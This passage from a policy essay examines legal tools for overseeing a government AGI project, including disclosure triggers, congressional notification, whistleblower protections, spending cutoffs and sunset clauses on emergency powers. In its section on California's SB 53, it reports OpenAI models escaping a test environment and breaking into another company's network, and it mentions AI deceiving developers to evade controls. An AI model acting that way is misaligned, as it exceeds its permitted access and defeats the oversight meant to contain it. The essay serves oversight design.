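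An honest member can also sign a false statement. Between 2002 and 2006, only the presiding judge of the surveillance court knew about STELLARWIND. The other judges could sincerely have certified that nobody had refused them anything, because they didn't know what to ask for. A partial remedy is to require the project's director to sign a matching form certifying that the board has a complete list of large training runs and of everyone with access to the resulting models. Lying on the form would be a crime, but a director with a secret legal opinion might not believe the statement was false.

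False alarms would weaken the signal over time. A member might be ill or miss the deadline, and a government shutdown could close the board's office for weeks. The statute could let members sign from anywhere and could keep the board's staff working during a shutdown. It should also require the congressional intelligence committees to question the member in private within a few days of a missing form, because the missing form alone wouldn't show what was wrong.

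## Duties to disclose when a set event occurs

Under a duty to disclose, Congress names an event in advance, called a trigger, and when it happens someone in the project must report it to someone outside, whether or not anybody has asked. By contrast, a form that a board member signs every 60 days can reflect only what the project has shown that member.

A duty to disclose has five parts: the event that triggers it, the person who must notice the event, the people who must be told, the deadline, and the consequence if nobody reports. The federal laws described below are fairly precise about events and deadlines but mostly leave out the consequence, so an official who stays silent usually faces no penalty.

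### Calendar, compute and capabilities

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), each time "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for gains from better algorithms. She takes possible factors from the AI companies' own safety frameworks, which in 2025 called for new tests at every twofold rise at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

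The choice of factor makes a large difference. Suppose effective compute grows 100-fold from a model that the overseer has already examined:

| Report due at every | Levels that trigger a report | Reports | Unreported growth by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| twofold rise | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 1.6-fold |
| fourfold rise | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 1.6-fold |
| sixfold rise | 6, 36 | 2 | 2.8-fold |

If this growth took two years at a steady rate, the doubling rule would require a report about every three and a half months, and the sixfold rule about every nine months. A quarterly schedule would produce eight reports. Under the sixfold rule, the project could grow from 36 to almost 216 times its starting level without owing another report.

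The calendar trigger is the hardest to deny because everyone knows the date. But a team can start and finish a short training run between two reports. A team that finds something alarming the day after a report can also wait three months to disclose it.

A compute trigger depends on the project's own estimate. An outsider can count chips, but how much the algorithms have improved is open to argument. A training run that uses 50% more hardware and algorithms twice as efficient has tripled effective compute. A team that credits the algorithms with only a 30% gain can report 1.95 times the previous figure and avoid a rule that requires disclosure when effective compute doubles. It could also leave out post-training, or use its computing power to run thousands of copies of an existing model, which isn't training.

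A capability trigger works only if somebody runs the right test. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report their plans and safety-test results for very large models. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order didn't require any particular test. A team that would rather not know about a dangerous ability can test the model with weak prompts or call a bad result preliminary. The team also doesn't have to report a dangerous ability that isn't on the list of triggers. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the reporting thresholds well below the levels at which the project must stop. This allows for small errors in a test but doesn't help if nobody runs it.

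Each of the three triggers can catch some of what the others miss, which is a good reason to have them all. An unreported capability should at least appear in the next quarterly report, if the team has to list on the form which tests it did not run.

Her reports would go to the board, to named executive officials, and to the project's audit and risk-monitoring teams, but to nobody in Congress. For urgent warnings, she suggests a system modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report, in its first year CRITIC cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could transmit it. She thinks the NSA could run the AGI version too. That seems unwise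 if the NSA is involved in the project, because the engineer's warning would have to pass through one of the agencies it might embarrass.

### What the executive must tell Congress

The president must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still being planned. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that the notification laws qualify this duty to allow for the protection of sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the intelligence agencies' own directive lets each agency decide which of its activities are significant enough to report and gives it 14 days from that decision to report them. The 14-day period therefore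 does not begin until the agency makes that decision.

#### Covert action

The strictest rules apply to covert action, meaning efforts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary before it begins, or within 48 hours if there is no time to write one first. The president must also normally report the finding to the committees before the action begins, but Congress does not vote on whether it goes ahead.

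In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may disclose a finding to only eight people: the party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?* notes that the law does not define extraordinary circumstances. After 180 days, the other committee members must get either the finding or a reason they still can't see it.

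The eight members of Congress briefed on sensitive covert actions can object privately to the president. But according to Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, critics complained that members who received these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Officials also brief just the four committee leaders on sensitive activities other than covert action, though no statute provides for this practice.

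The president can withhold advance notice from the eight, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion". In 1991 the committees said this meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to give notice that quickly, but that the Constitution allowed him to wait longer.

An AGI project would probably not count as covert action until someone used the system against another country, because training a model in the United States does not influence conditions abroad. Even then, officials might call the operation a traditional military activity, which the covert-action law exempts. A 2018 law put secret military operations in cyberspace in that category. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon tended to label intelligence gathering as preparation for battle whenever it had the "slightest nexus" to a theoretical future operation.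 The armed services and appropriations committees receive quarterly briefings on military cyber operations and written notice of the most sensitive ones within 48 hours, but the intelligence committees may be told nothing.

#### Special access programmes

An AGI project would fit more naturally under the rules for special access programmes, which only a few named people may see. The Pentagon cannot start one until 30 days after it has notified the defence committees. Under the U.S. Code, the defence secretary can then leave information out of the regular reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The secretary must give the missing information, with a justification, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. This waiver leaves the programme with only a handful of overseers in Congress, most of whom have few technical staff they may consult.

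Other versions of these rules are looser. The head of the agency that builds nuclear weapons can waive even the 30-day wait, according to the text published by GovInfo. For a related class of restricted Pentagon programmes, the secretary may start early to prevent exceptionally grave harm and tell the committees within ten days, as PolicyRisk summarises the law. Congress set the requirement for annual reports on special access programmes to end on 31 December 2021, according to a legal note reproduced by CustomsMobile, so those reports may no longer be compulsory.

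The main trigger for disclosure in this system is the start of a programme. A project could notify the committees about a modest research effort, wait 30 days, and then train far more powerful models without starting a new programme.

### How late the notice has come

Nobody outside the government can say how often presidents have limited or delayed notice. Erwin found the historical record unclear, including on whether presidents gave the required explanations. Leaks, investigations or changes of leadership revealed the known failures.

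President Carter's CIA director briefed the committees on two operations to get Americans out of Iran only after they were over. One of them, the failed helicopter rescue of April 1980, led Congress to create the procedure for telling eight leaders. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, thought presidents would trust a smaller group more easily.

President Reagan did not use the procedure when he secretly sold weapons to Iran. In a finding he signed in January 1986, he told the CIA director not to inform Congress, and members found out almost ten months later, when a Lebanese magazine broke the story. That December the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that the phrase "timely fashion" left the president almost complete discretion over when to notify Congress.

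Delays after 2001 were longer. The CIA told the leaders of the intelligence committees about its harsh interrogations in September 2002, after it had begun using them. It first briefed the rest of the Senate committee four years later, on the day President George W. Bush told the public. In June 2009 the CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, learned of a 2001 plan to send teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders. He cancelled it and told the committees the next day. Some officials argued that the agency had owed no notice in those eight years because the plan had never become operational. An AGI project could likewise argue that it owed no notice of a model it had trained but not yet used.

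The 48-hour report under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a better record. Presidents must send one to Congress after putting troops into hostilities without a declaration of war, and by 2017 they had sent more than 160. It helps that journalists can usually see a war, that the deadline is a fixed number of hours, and that the report goes to the leaders of both houses, often in unclassified form. But "hostilities" has no definition either, and President Reagan sent no report when he put military advisers into El Salvador in 1981. All but one of the reports sent by 2017 avoided citing the clause that would have started the law's limit on how long troops can stay. The report is also due only after troops have gone in. The administration did not tell congressional leaders before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio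 said that telling them could have endangered the mission.

That argument is reasonable for a raid that lasts a few hours, but much weaker for a months-long training run, where no soldier's life depends on surprise.

### The complaint that the Justice Department stopped

Under the 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers, a single employee can start the disclosure process by taking an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

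On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had used his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election, mainly by pressing Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire asked the Justice Department for advice instead of forwarding it.

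OLC concluded on 3 September that the director had no duty to forward the whistleblower's complaint. The statute covered serious problems in an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and OLC reasoned that a president's telephone call with a foreign leader was not one. That reading was plausible, but nearly 70 inspectors general later signed a letter calling it wrong and warning that it would discourage whistleblowers. They objected most to OLC overruling the official Congress had chosen to decide what was urgent.

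The duty to disclose failed, but the secret lasted only a few more weeks because Atkinson wrote to the committees on 9 September. He told them that a complaint existed and that he and Maguire disagreed about it, but did not reveal its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, newspapers found out what the complaint was about, and on 25 September the administration let the committees read it. President Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

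An AGI statute should protect the kind of letter that Atkinson sent, which revealed no secrets but was enough for Congress to start asking questions. In 2022 Congress rewrote the definition of an urgent concern to cover intelligence activities across the federal government, and gave the inspectors general authority to decide what qualifies. OLC could still interpret another term, such as "intelligence activity", which may or may not include training an AI model.

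### State and European rules stop at national security

Private developers now have reporting duties that mostly would not apply to a government project. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest companies must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state.

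The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network, without being told to do either. It is doubtful whether the law required OpenAI to report this, since nobody was hurt and the episode began in an internal evaluation.

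The exemptions in California's SB 53 are important for an AGI project. The law does not cover catastrophic risks from lawful federal government activity. Companies may redact their published safety documents to protect national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. If a federal contract strictly conflicts with the law, the contract prevails, so an agency could write secrecy into its agreement with a developer. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for an incident report.

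No state could close this gap alone, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies without permission from Congress. In Hancock v. Train (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require army bases and other federal facilities to obtain its air pollution permits. Congress then changed the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities obey such rules, but let the president exempt them in the paramount interest of the country.

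Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations of training, or once the developer knows that it will. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the act sets a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights. But the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A European AGI project inside a defence ministry could use that exclusion, at least until someone also put its system to civilian use.

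### Letters and bills in 2026

At the federal level, most disclosure about advanced AI is still voluntary. In September, six companies signed a White House pledge to adopt internal controls and accept independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation.

Congress has had to ask for information that no law entitles it to receive. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the June order that had cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone within hours of the order. According to the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the government and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days before the last restrictions ended. The government's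 original reason was an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow way around one model's safeguards.

The senators asked nine questions, including which legal powers the administration was using, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. One of them, Mark Warner, was vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and so one of the eight leaders who may be told about the most secret operations. He had to ask for an explanation of an export order in an open letter, because nothing had triggered a duty to explain it to him.

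A House subcommittee had already proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon, with protection for those who report, but left most details open, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026). In September, senators proposed disclosure rules, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

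A Senate bill that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced in October would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to tell the Pentagon about national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

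Regular certification is a sensible way to keep the access lists current. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, so if the Pentagon ran the AGI project, they would reach the people in charge and nobody who oversees them. A company could also delay the start of the seven-day period by taking its time to decide whether a problem is material.

Later that month Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to build new AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), also includes the idea and borrows from the reports that listed companies file for investors. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had taken over their research.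 They would report the share of their computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that a person had checked. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight.

These measures would fill a gap in the compute trigger, which misses work done by many copies of an existing model. They are harder to dispute than effective compute, since a log can record which jobs ran on which chips. ARI would penalise developers for knowingly false statements but never for truthful disclosures, and would protect those who correct honest mistakes. For a government project, Congress would have to name a recipient outside the executive branch.

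### Relying on the people inside

Someone has to notice the event and be willing to report it. In an AGI project, that person will usually be an engineer who could lose their security clearance and income, and whose manager wants the training run to finish.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve technical disputes, not just record them. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines the employee's objection. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, though colleagues on a small team would probably guess who raised it. She also finds the legal protection uncertain, because a contractor must show a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. She cites a proposal to protect anyone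 who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

A larger gap in the contractor law is that it does not apply to the intelligence agencies. People who work for them have separate protections, but the executive branch enforces those protections itself, and an employee generally can't take a retaliation claim to court.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to the Associated Press, the three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being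 told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about what its staff may send to outsiders, and someone with a genuine concern can break them. But colleagues who can't see the evidence are likely to become more cautious about raising concerns themselves. SB 53 might not protect staff who go to an outside tester, since it covers safety staff who go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. In a classified project, an engineer accused of mishandling information could lose their clearance and be prosecuted.

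A statute can reduce an engineer's risk in reporting by naming who may receive reports, so that a report to any of them can never count as mishandling secrets. It can also make reporting an ordinary duty of the job. If engineers must file a notice whenever a test score passes a set threshold, they can do so without accusing anyone, and they would break the rules by staying silent.

### Making silence costly

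#### Personal certificates

Some proposals make one named person answerable. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and a transparency proposal published by Anthropic would also require the developer to confirm, before deploying a model, that it has carried out its safety plan. A personal signature makes it harder for an official to claim later that somebody else was handling the matter. But it does little good if the signer can't check the facts. Attorney General Ashcroft, for example, certified the STELLARWIND surveillance programme for two years while most of the lawyers who could have advised him had no access to it.

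The nuclear weapons laboratories offer a better model. Each year their directors must state in writing whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. Cabinet secretaries and the president can add comments but must pass the directors' statements to Congress unchanged. If the president misses the March deadline, the directors must brief the defence committees themselves by the end of that month. The heads of an AGI project's safety and security teams could report in the same way. The president could still stop a report by dismissing them, but would have to do so before they signed, in every reporting period.

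#### Several recipients at once

In 2019 Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, could withhold a whistleblower complaint from the congressional intelligence committees because it had to pass through him. If the law had sent it to the committees on the same day, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that he did not have to forward it would have come too late to matter. A notice from an AGI project should go to the board, the inspector general and the leaders of the intelligence and defence committees at the same time, and every copy should name all the recipients so that none of them can deny having received it.

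When the trigger is compute use, meters in the data centre could send the notice automatically. They would count the chips in use and transmit the total through a one-way link, which lets data out but nothing in. Outsiders would have to inspect the meters, and officials could still train a model at a site that has none. The meters also wouldn't measure what a model is able to do.

More recipients mean more chances of a leak, but the notice can be very short. A sentence such as "a listed capability has appeared in a model under training" gives a spy much less information than the test report would. Each recipient could then read the details in a secure room.

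#### Money that stops

The strongest remedy is to make spending conditional on the report, as with an approval board's consent. Congress tried this in 1974, when it barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations unless the president approved them and reported them in a timely fashion. This ended deniable verbal orders. But the CIA pays for new covert operations from a contingency fund that Congress fills in advance, so the money is already there when an operation begins. In the Iran affair, officials also used profits from the arms sales to supply rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off funds.

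Congress can impose smaller penalties for failing to disclose. In December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until he handed over videos of strikes on boats and some overdue reports. This embarrasses the secretary but does not slow the strikes.

An AGI statute could instead stop payments for computing power when a certificate is overdue. Hardware suppliers and data-centre operators would be paid only with a receipt showing that the outside recipients had the report. Failing to file would then stop the project, which would give officials a reason to file on time.

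The rule needs a grace period, because a clerical mistake should not idle a data centre worth billions. Perhaps five days would cover most honest delays. After that, new training and wider use of the models should stop. Guards and the staff who monitor models already running should keep working, because a dispute over a late form should not leave a dangerous system unattended.

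## Time limits on emergency powers

A time limit ends a project's authority after a set period, even if its paperwork is perfect, and officials have to ask for that authority again. It therefore affects projects that file their reports on time, which stopping payments for late reports does not.

Two devices can limit how long emergency powers last. Later confirmation lets the executive act at once but requires a reviewer to approve the action within days. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Later confirmation usually covers one action, such as a wiretap, while a sunset clause can cover everything a programme does for years. With either device, a lot depends on who must act for the power to continue.

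### Act now, ask a judge within days

FISA, the surveillance law that President Bush bypassed with STELLARWIND, has an emergency procedure. The attorney general can authorize surveillance without a court order if there is no time to get one and the facts would justify one, but must tell a judge of the surveillance court at once and apply for an order within seven days.

If the judge refuses, or nobody applies, the surveillance must stop. The government then can't use the results as evidence. It also can't use or disclose what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the attorney general finds a threat of death or serious injury.

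The limit was 24 hours in 1978. Congress raised it to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Attorney General Ashcroft told senators in 2003 that he had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations in about a year, over three times the total for the 23 years before the attacks of 11 September.

A British judicial commissioner must review an urgent interception warrant within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, officials must stop the interception as soon as they reasonably can, and the commissioner can order them to destroy what they collected or limit how they use it. Even an approved urgent warrant expires after five working days unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval, whereas an ordinary warrant lasts six months.

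In both countries, the surveillance ends unless a judge approves it in time, so the executive gains nothing by keeping the papers from the judge or leaving the judge's post empty. The American court is also hard to disable because it has 11 judges, and any one of them can decide an application.

From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. Judge Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, responded in 2013 that the court had required substantive changes to about 24% of applications over three months. These figures combine ordinary and emergency applications, so they don't show how closely the judges examine emergency claims.

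An executive can argue that even this procedure is too slow. Alberto Gonzales, by then attorney general, defended STELLARWIND in 2006 by arguing that lawyers had to establish the facts before emergency surveillance could begin. Congress had already tripled the time for applying to the court, but that did not reduce the work required before surveillance started.

An AGI statute could copy most of this for small, reversible steps, such as giving a model more processors for a weekend to repair a power grid, because a refusal would put the project roughly back where it was.

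### Why ending an emergency now takes two-thirds of Congress

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in effect, the oldest of them President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. President Truman had declared another during the Korean War, and presidents later used it to obtain powers for the Vietnam War (Little, 2025, *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*).

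The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four national emergencies then in effect. It requires a president to declare an emergency publicly and say which statutory powers he or she will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Each house of Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. Originally, a simple majority in both houses could do so without the president's signature.

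The Supreme Court removed that last check in its 1983 decision INS v. Chadha. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student, to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives voted to cancel their decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The check in the emergencies law required votes in both houses but not presentation to the president, so it was invalid too. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

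If every member votes, ending an emergency over a president's objection now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51. The law still has a sunset clause, but the president can renew the emergency each year by signing a notice. A president with 34 reliable senators can therefore keep an emergency going indefinitely.

In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden, who had planned to end it a month later, signed the resolution.

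The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, of which about 51 were still in force. The Preamble gives a figure of 48, and the number depends partly on how one counts orders that modify older emergencies. The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, though the hostages came home in January 1981. Thirteen of those in force date from 2006 or earlier. President Trump has since added one about foreign-made equipment for the power grid, according to Little.

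Most of the long-lived emergencies support economic sanctions. These may well be good policy, but Congress could put the ones it wants to keep into ordinary law. Renewing the emergency is easier for everyone, so the annual renewal has become routine paperwork. A 1995 emergency concerning Iran is still in force, although the Brennan Center notes that it technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House sent the renewal notice late.

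Emergency declarations could matter to an AGI project. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly 100 statutory provisions require only a declared emergency, and that courts often refuse to review whether the emergency is real. One of these provisions waives limits on how the president may direct investment in domestic industry under the Defense Production Act, a law that could also help a government take over AI development. President Trump made this waiver available by declaring an energy emergency on his first day back in office, and he extended the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. A president could plausibly use a similar declaration to fund data centres.

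Some members of Congress want emergencies to end by default instead of continuing. The Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Article One Act* (2026) would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would allow 20 days, but would count only days when the chambers are in session, so the limit could stretch to two months or more. Either rule should survive Chadha, because the approval would pass both houses and go to the president, and the emergency would end without action by either house if no approval passed.

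A president has little reason to sign such a bill. Diamond considers a veto by President Trump almost certain, and although Democrats won both houses in November, they lack the votes to override it. This is another reason to write an AGI project's time limits into the first law that funds it, while the president still needs Congress to approve the money.

### Three American powers and their end dates

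#### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act expanded surveillance, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006.

Congress extended three temporary surveillance powers several times. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Another, section 215 of the Patriot Act, allowed the FBI to demand business records. The third, created in 2004, covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. The NSA was using section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, but most members of Congress did not know this when they voted. In 2011 the administration sent Congress a classified letter describing the collection, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House.

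The next deadline was 1 June 2015, and by then Edward Snowden had made the bulk collection public. The provisions lapsed for about a day while the Senate debated. Congress then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. All three lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not revived them, although the FBI can still use them in investigations that began before that date.

The same sunset clause achieved almost nothing in 2011 but a good deal in 2015, mostly because the people voting knew more the second time. A renewal vote in a secret AGI project would resemble the 2011 vote unless members first received the board's reports, including any dissent.

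#### Section 702

Section 702 of FISA is a more recent test. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel American companies to help. The surveillance court approves general procedures rather than individual targets, in certifications that last up to a year. The database also contains messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications.

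Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. As the April 2026 expiry date approached, members who wanted a warrant rule refused to pass a renewal without changes. After a late-night standoff, they accepted a ten-day extension (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*), and a second extension moved the expiry date to 12 June.

Supporters of the law warned that intelligence would suffer if it lapsed. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quoted Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, saying the country could not go six months without it. But Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official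 loyal to him, as temporary head of the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The Senate declined to advance a long renewal. The House rejected another short one on 11 June (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

The surveillance continued after Congress let the power lapse. The court had approved new certifications on 17 March, about a month before the power's original expiry date, and a transition clause keeps existing certifications in force until they expire. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until March 2027, nine months after the lapse.

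Companies must also keep helping with surveillance after the law lapses. In 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 had expired and before Congress enacted Section 702, Yahoo refused to obey an order and lost in the surveillance court. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that a company that refuses now would face fines of at least $250,000 a day. It made this point before the lapse to rebut claims that the programme would "go dark" on 12 June, and the programme did not go dark.

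The transition clause is sensibly meant to keep a procedural quarrel in the Senate from ending surveillance of a suspected bomber at midnight. But the executive decides when to ask the court for new certifications, so it can ask shortly before a sunset and obtain up to another year of authority from a court that has no say in whether the law should continue.

After March 2027 the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) also describes a 6 June letter from two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley. They asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the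 gap. An order authorising what Congress had allowed to expire would raise the same legal question as STELLARWIND.

In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the defence bill, which has to pass every year. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, thinks the incoming Democratic majority is more likely to reform the law, which gives supporters of the existing programme a reason to hurry. Warner is among those pushing for renewal now. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, said he had never felt so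 close to real reform.

The sunset has given Wyden's side bargaining power that it wouldn't have had against a permanent law, but it hasn't yet changed what the agencies may collect.

#### The 2001 authorisation of force

Three days after the attacks of 11 September, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. Only one member of Congress, in the House, voted no. The authorisation has no end date. By 2016 presidents had cited it for operations in 14 countries. In 2014 President Obama relied on it to fight Islamic State, a group that al-Qaeda had disowned a few months earlier. It was also the second legal basis for STELLARWIND's warrantless interception, a use few members can have expected when they voted.

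Congress has discussed replacing the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force for years. In December 2025 it repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for wars against Iraq but left the 2001 one in place. Members who want to end it need a majority, and probably two-thirds if the president objects. If it had included a sunset clause, the members who want to keep it would have needed a majority to renew it.

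A time limit can fail if officials argue that it doesn't cover what they are doing. The War Powers Resolution generally gives a president 60 days to get approval from Congress after sending troops into hostilities. As that deadline approached during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation was too limited to count as "hostilities" and continued it. An AGI project could similarly argue that its work does not count as "training".

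### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger sunset, which he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator". After a major terrorist attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two while Congress met. A simple majority of Congress could then extend them for about two months. The next two-month extension would require 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

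He reasons that a frightened legislature will grant almost anything at first, so a high threshold on day one would be either useless or dangerous. Later, as the fear fades, a growing minority should be able to block another extension. In a full House, the thresholds would be 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes. South Africa's constitution is milder: a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once, and later extensions need 60%.

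Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to control the committees that oversee the emergency. This proposal gets less attention than the rising supermajorities he would require to renew emergency powers, but that voting rule depends on it, because a minority can't vote sensibly on renewal if the majority controls what information the minority gets.

American votes on security laws suggest how the escalator's rising vote thresholds might work in practice. The House passed the Patriot Act by 357 to 66, and that 84% majority would have met even the highest threshold. The House renewed the Act in 2006 with 67% of the vote, and renewed Section 702 with 61% in 2018 and 65% in 2024. None of these renewals would have met a 70% threshold, although members might have voted differently if a no vote had been more likely to end the power.

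Whether that counts for or against the escalator depends on how useful the powers are. If most of the daily briefing relies on Section 702, then about a third of the House could have shut down one of the country's best sources of intelligence, or traded its votes for something unrelated. Ackerman can answer that a majority that wants a power permanently should pass an ordinary law, with ordinary debate and court review, instead of calling it an emergency forever. That seems right in principle, but a majority that lacks 70% for an emergency power could then avoid the escalator by enacting the same power as ordinary law. And unless the escalator were in the Constitution, Congress could repeal it by simple majority if the president agreed.

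The best-known replies to Ackerman came from other constitutional lawyers. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that a country could enter a separate emergency regime and return from it unchanged. They feared that giving emergency powers a respectable procedure would make officials more willing to use them. David Cole objected to Ackerman's proposal to let the government temporarily detain people without the usual evidence. He argued that locking up innocent people is wrong even briefly, and that courts have protected liberty in emergencies better than Ackerman thinks.

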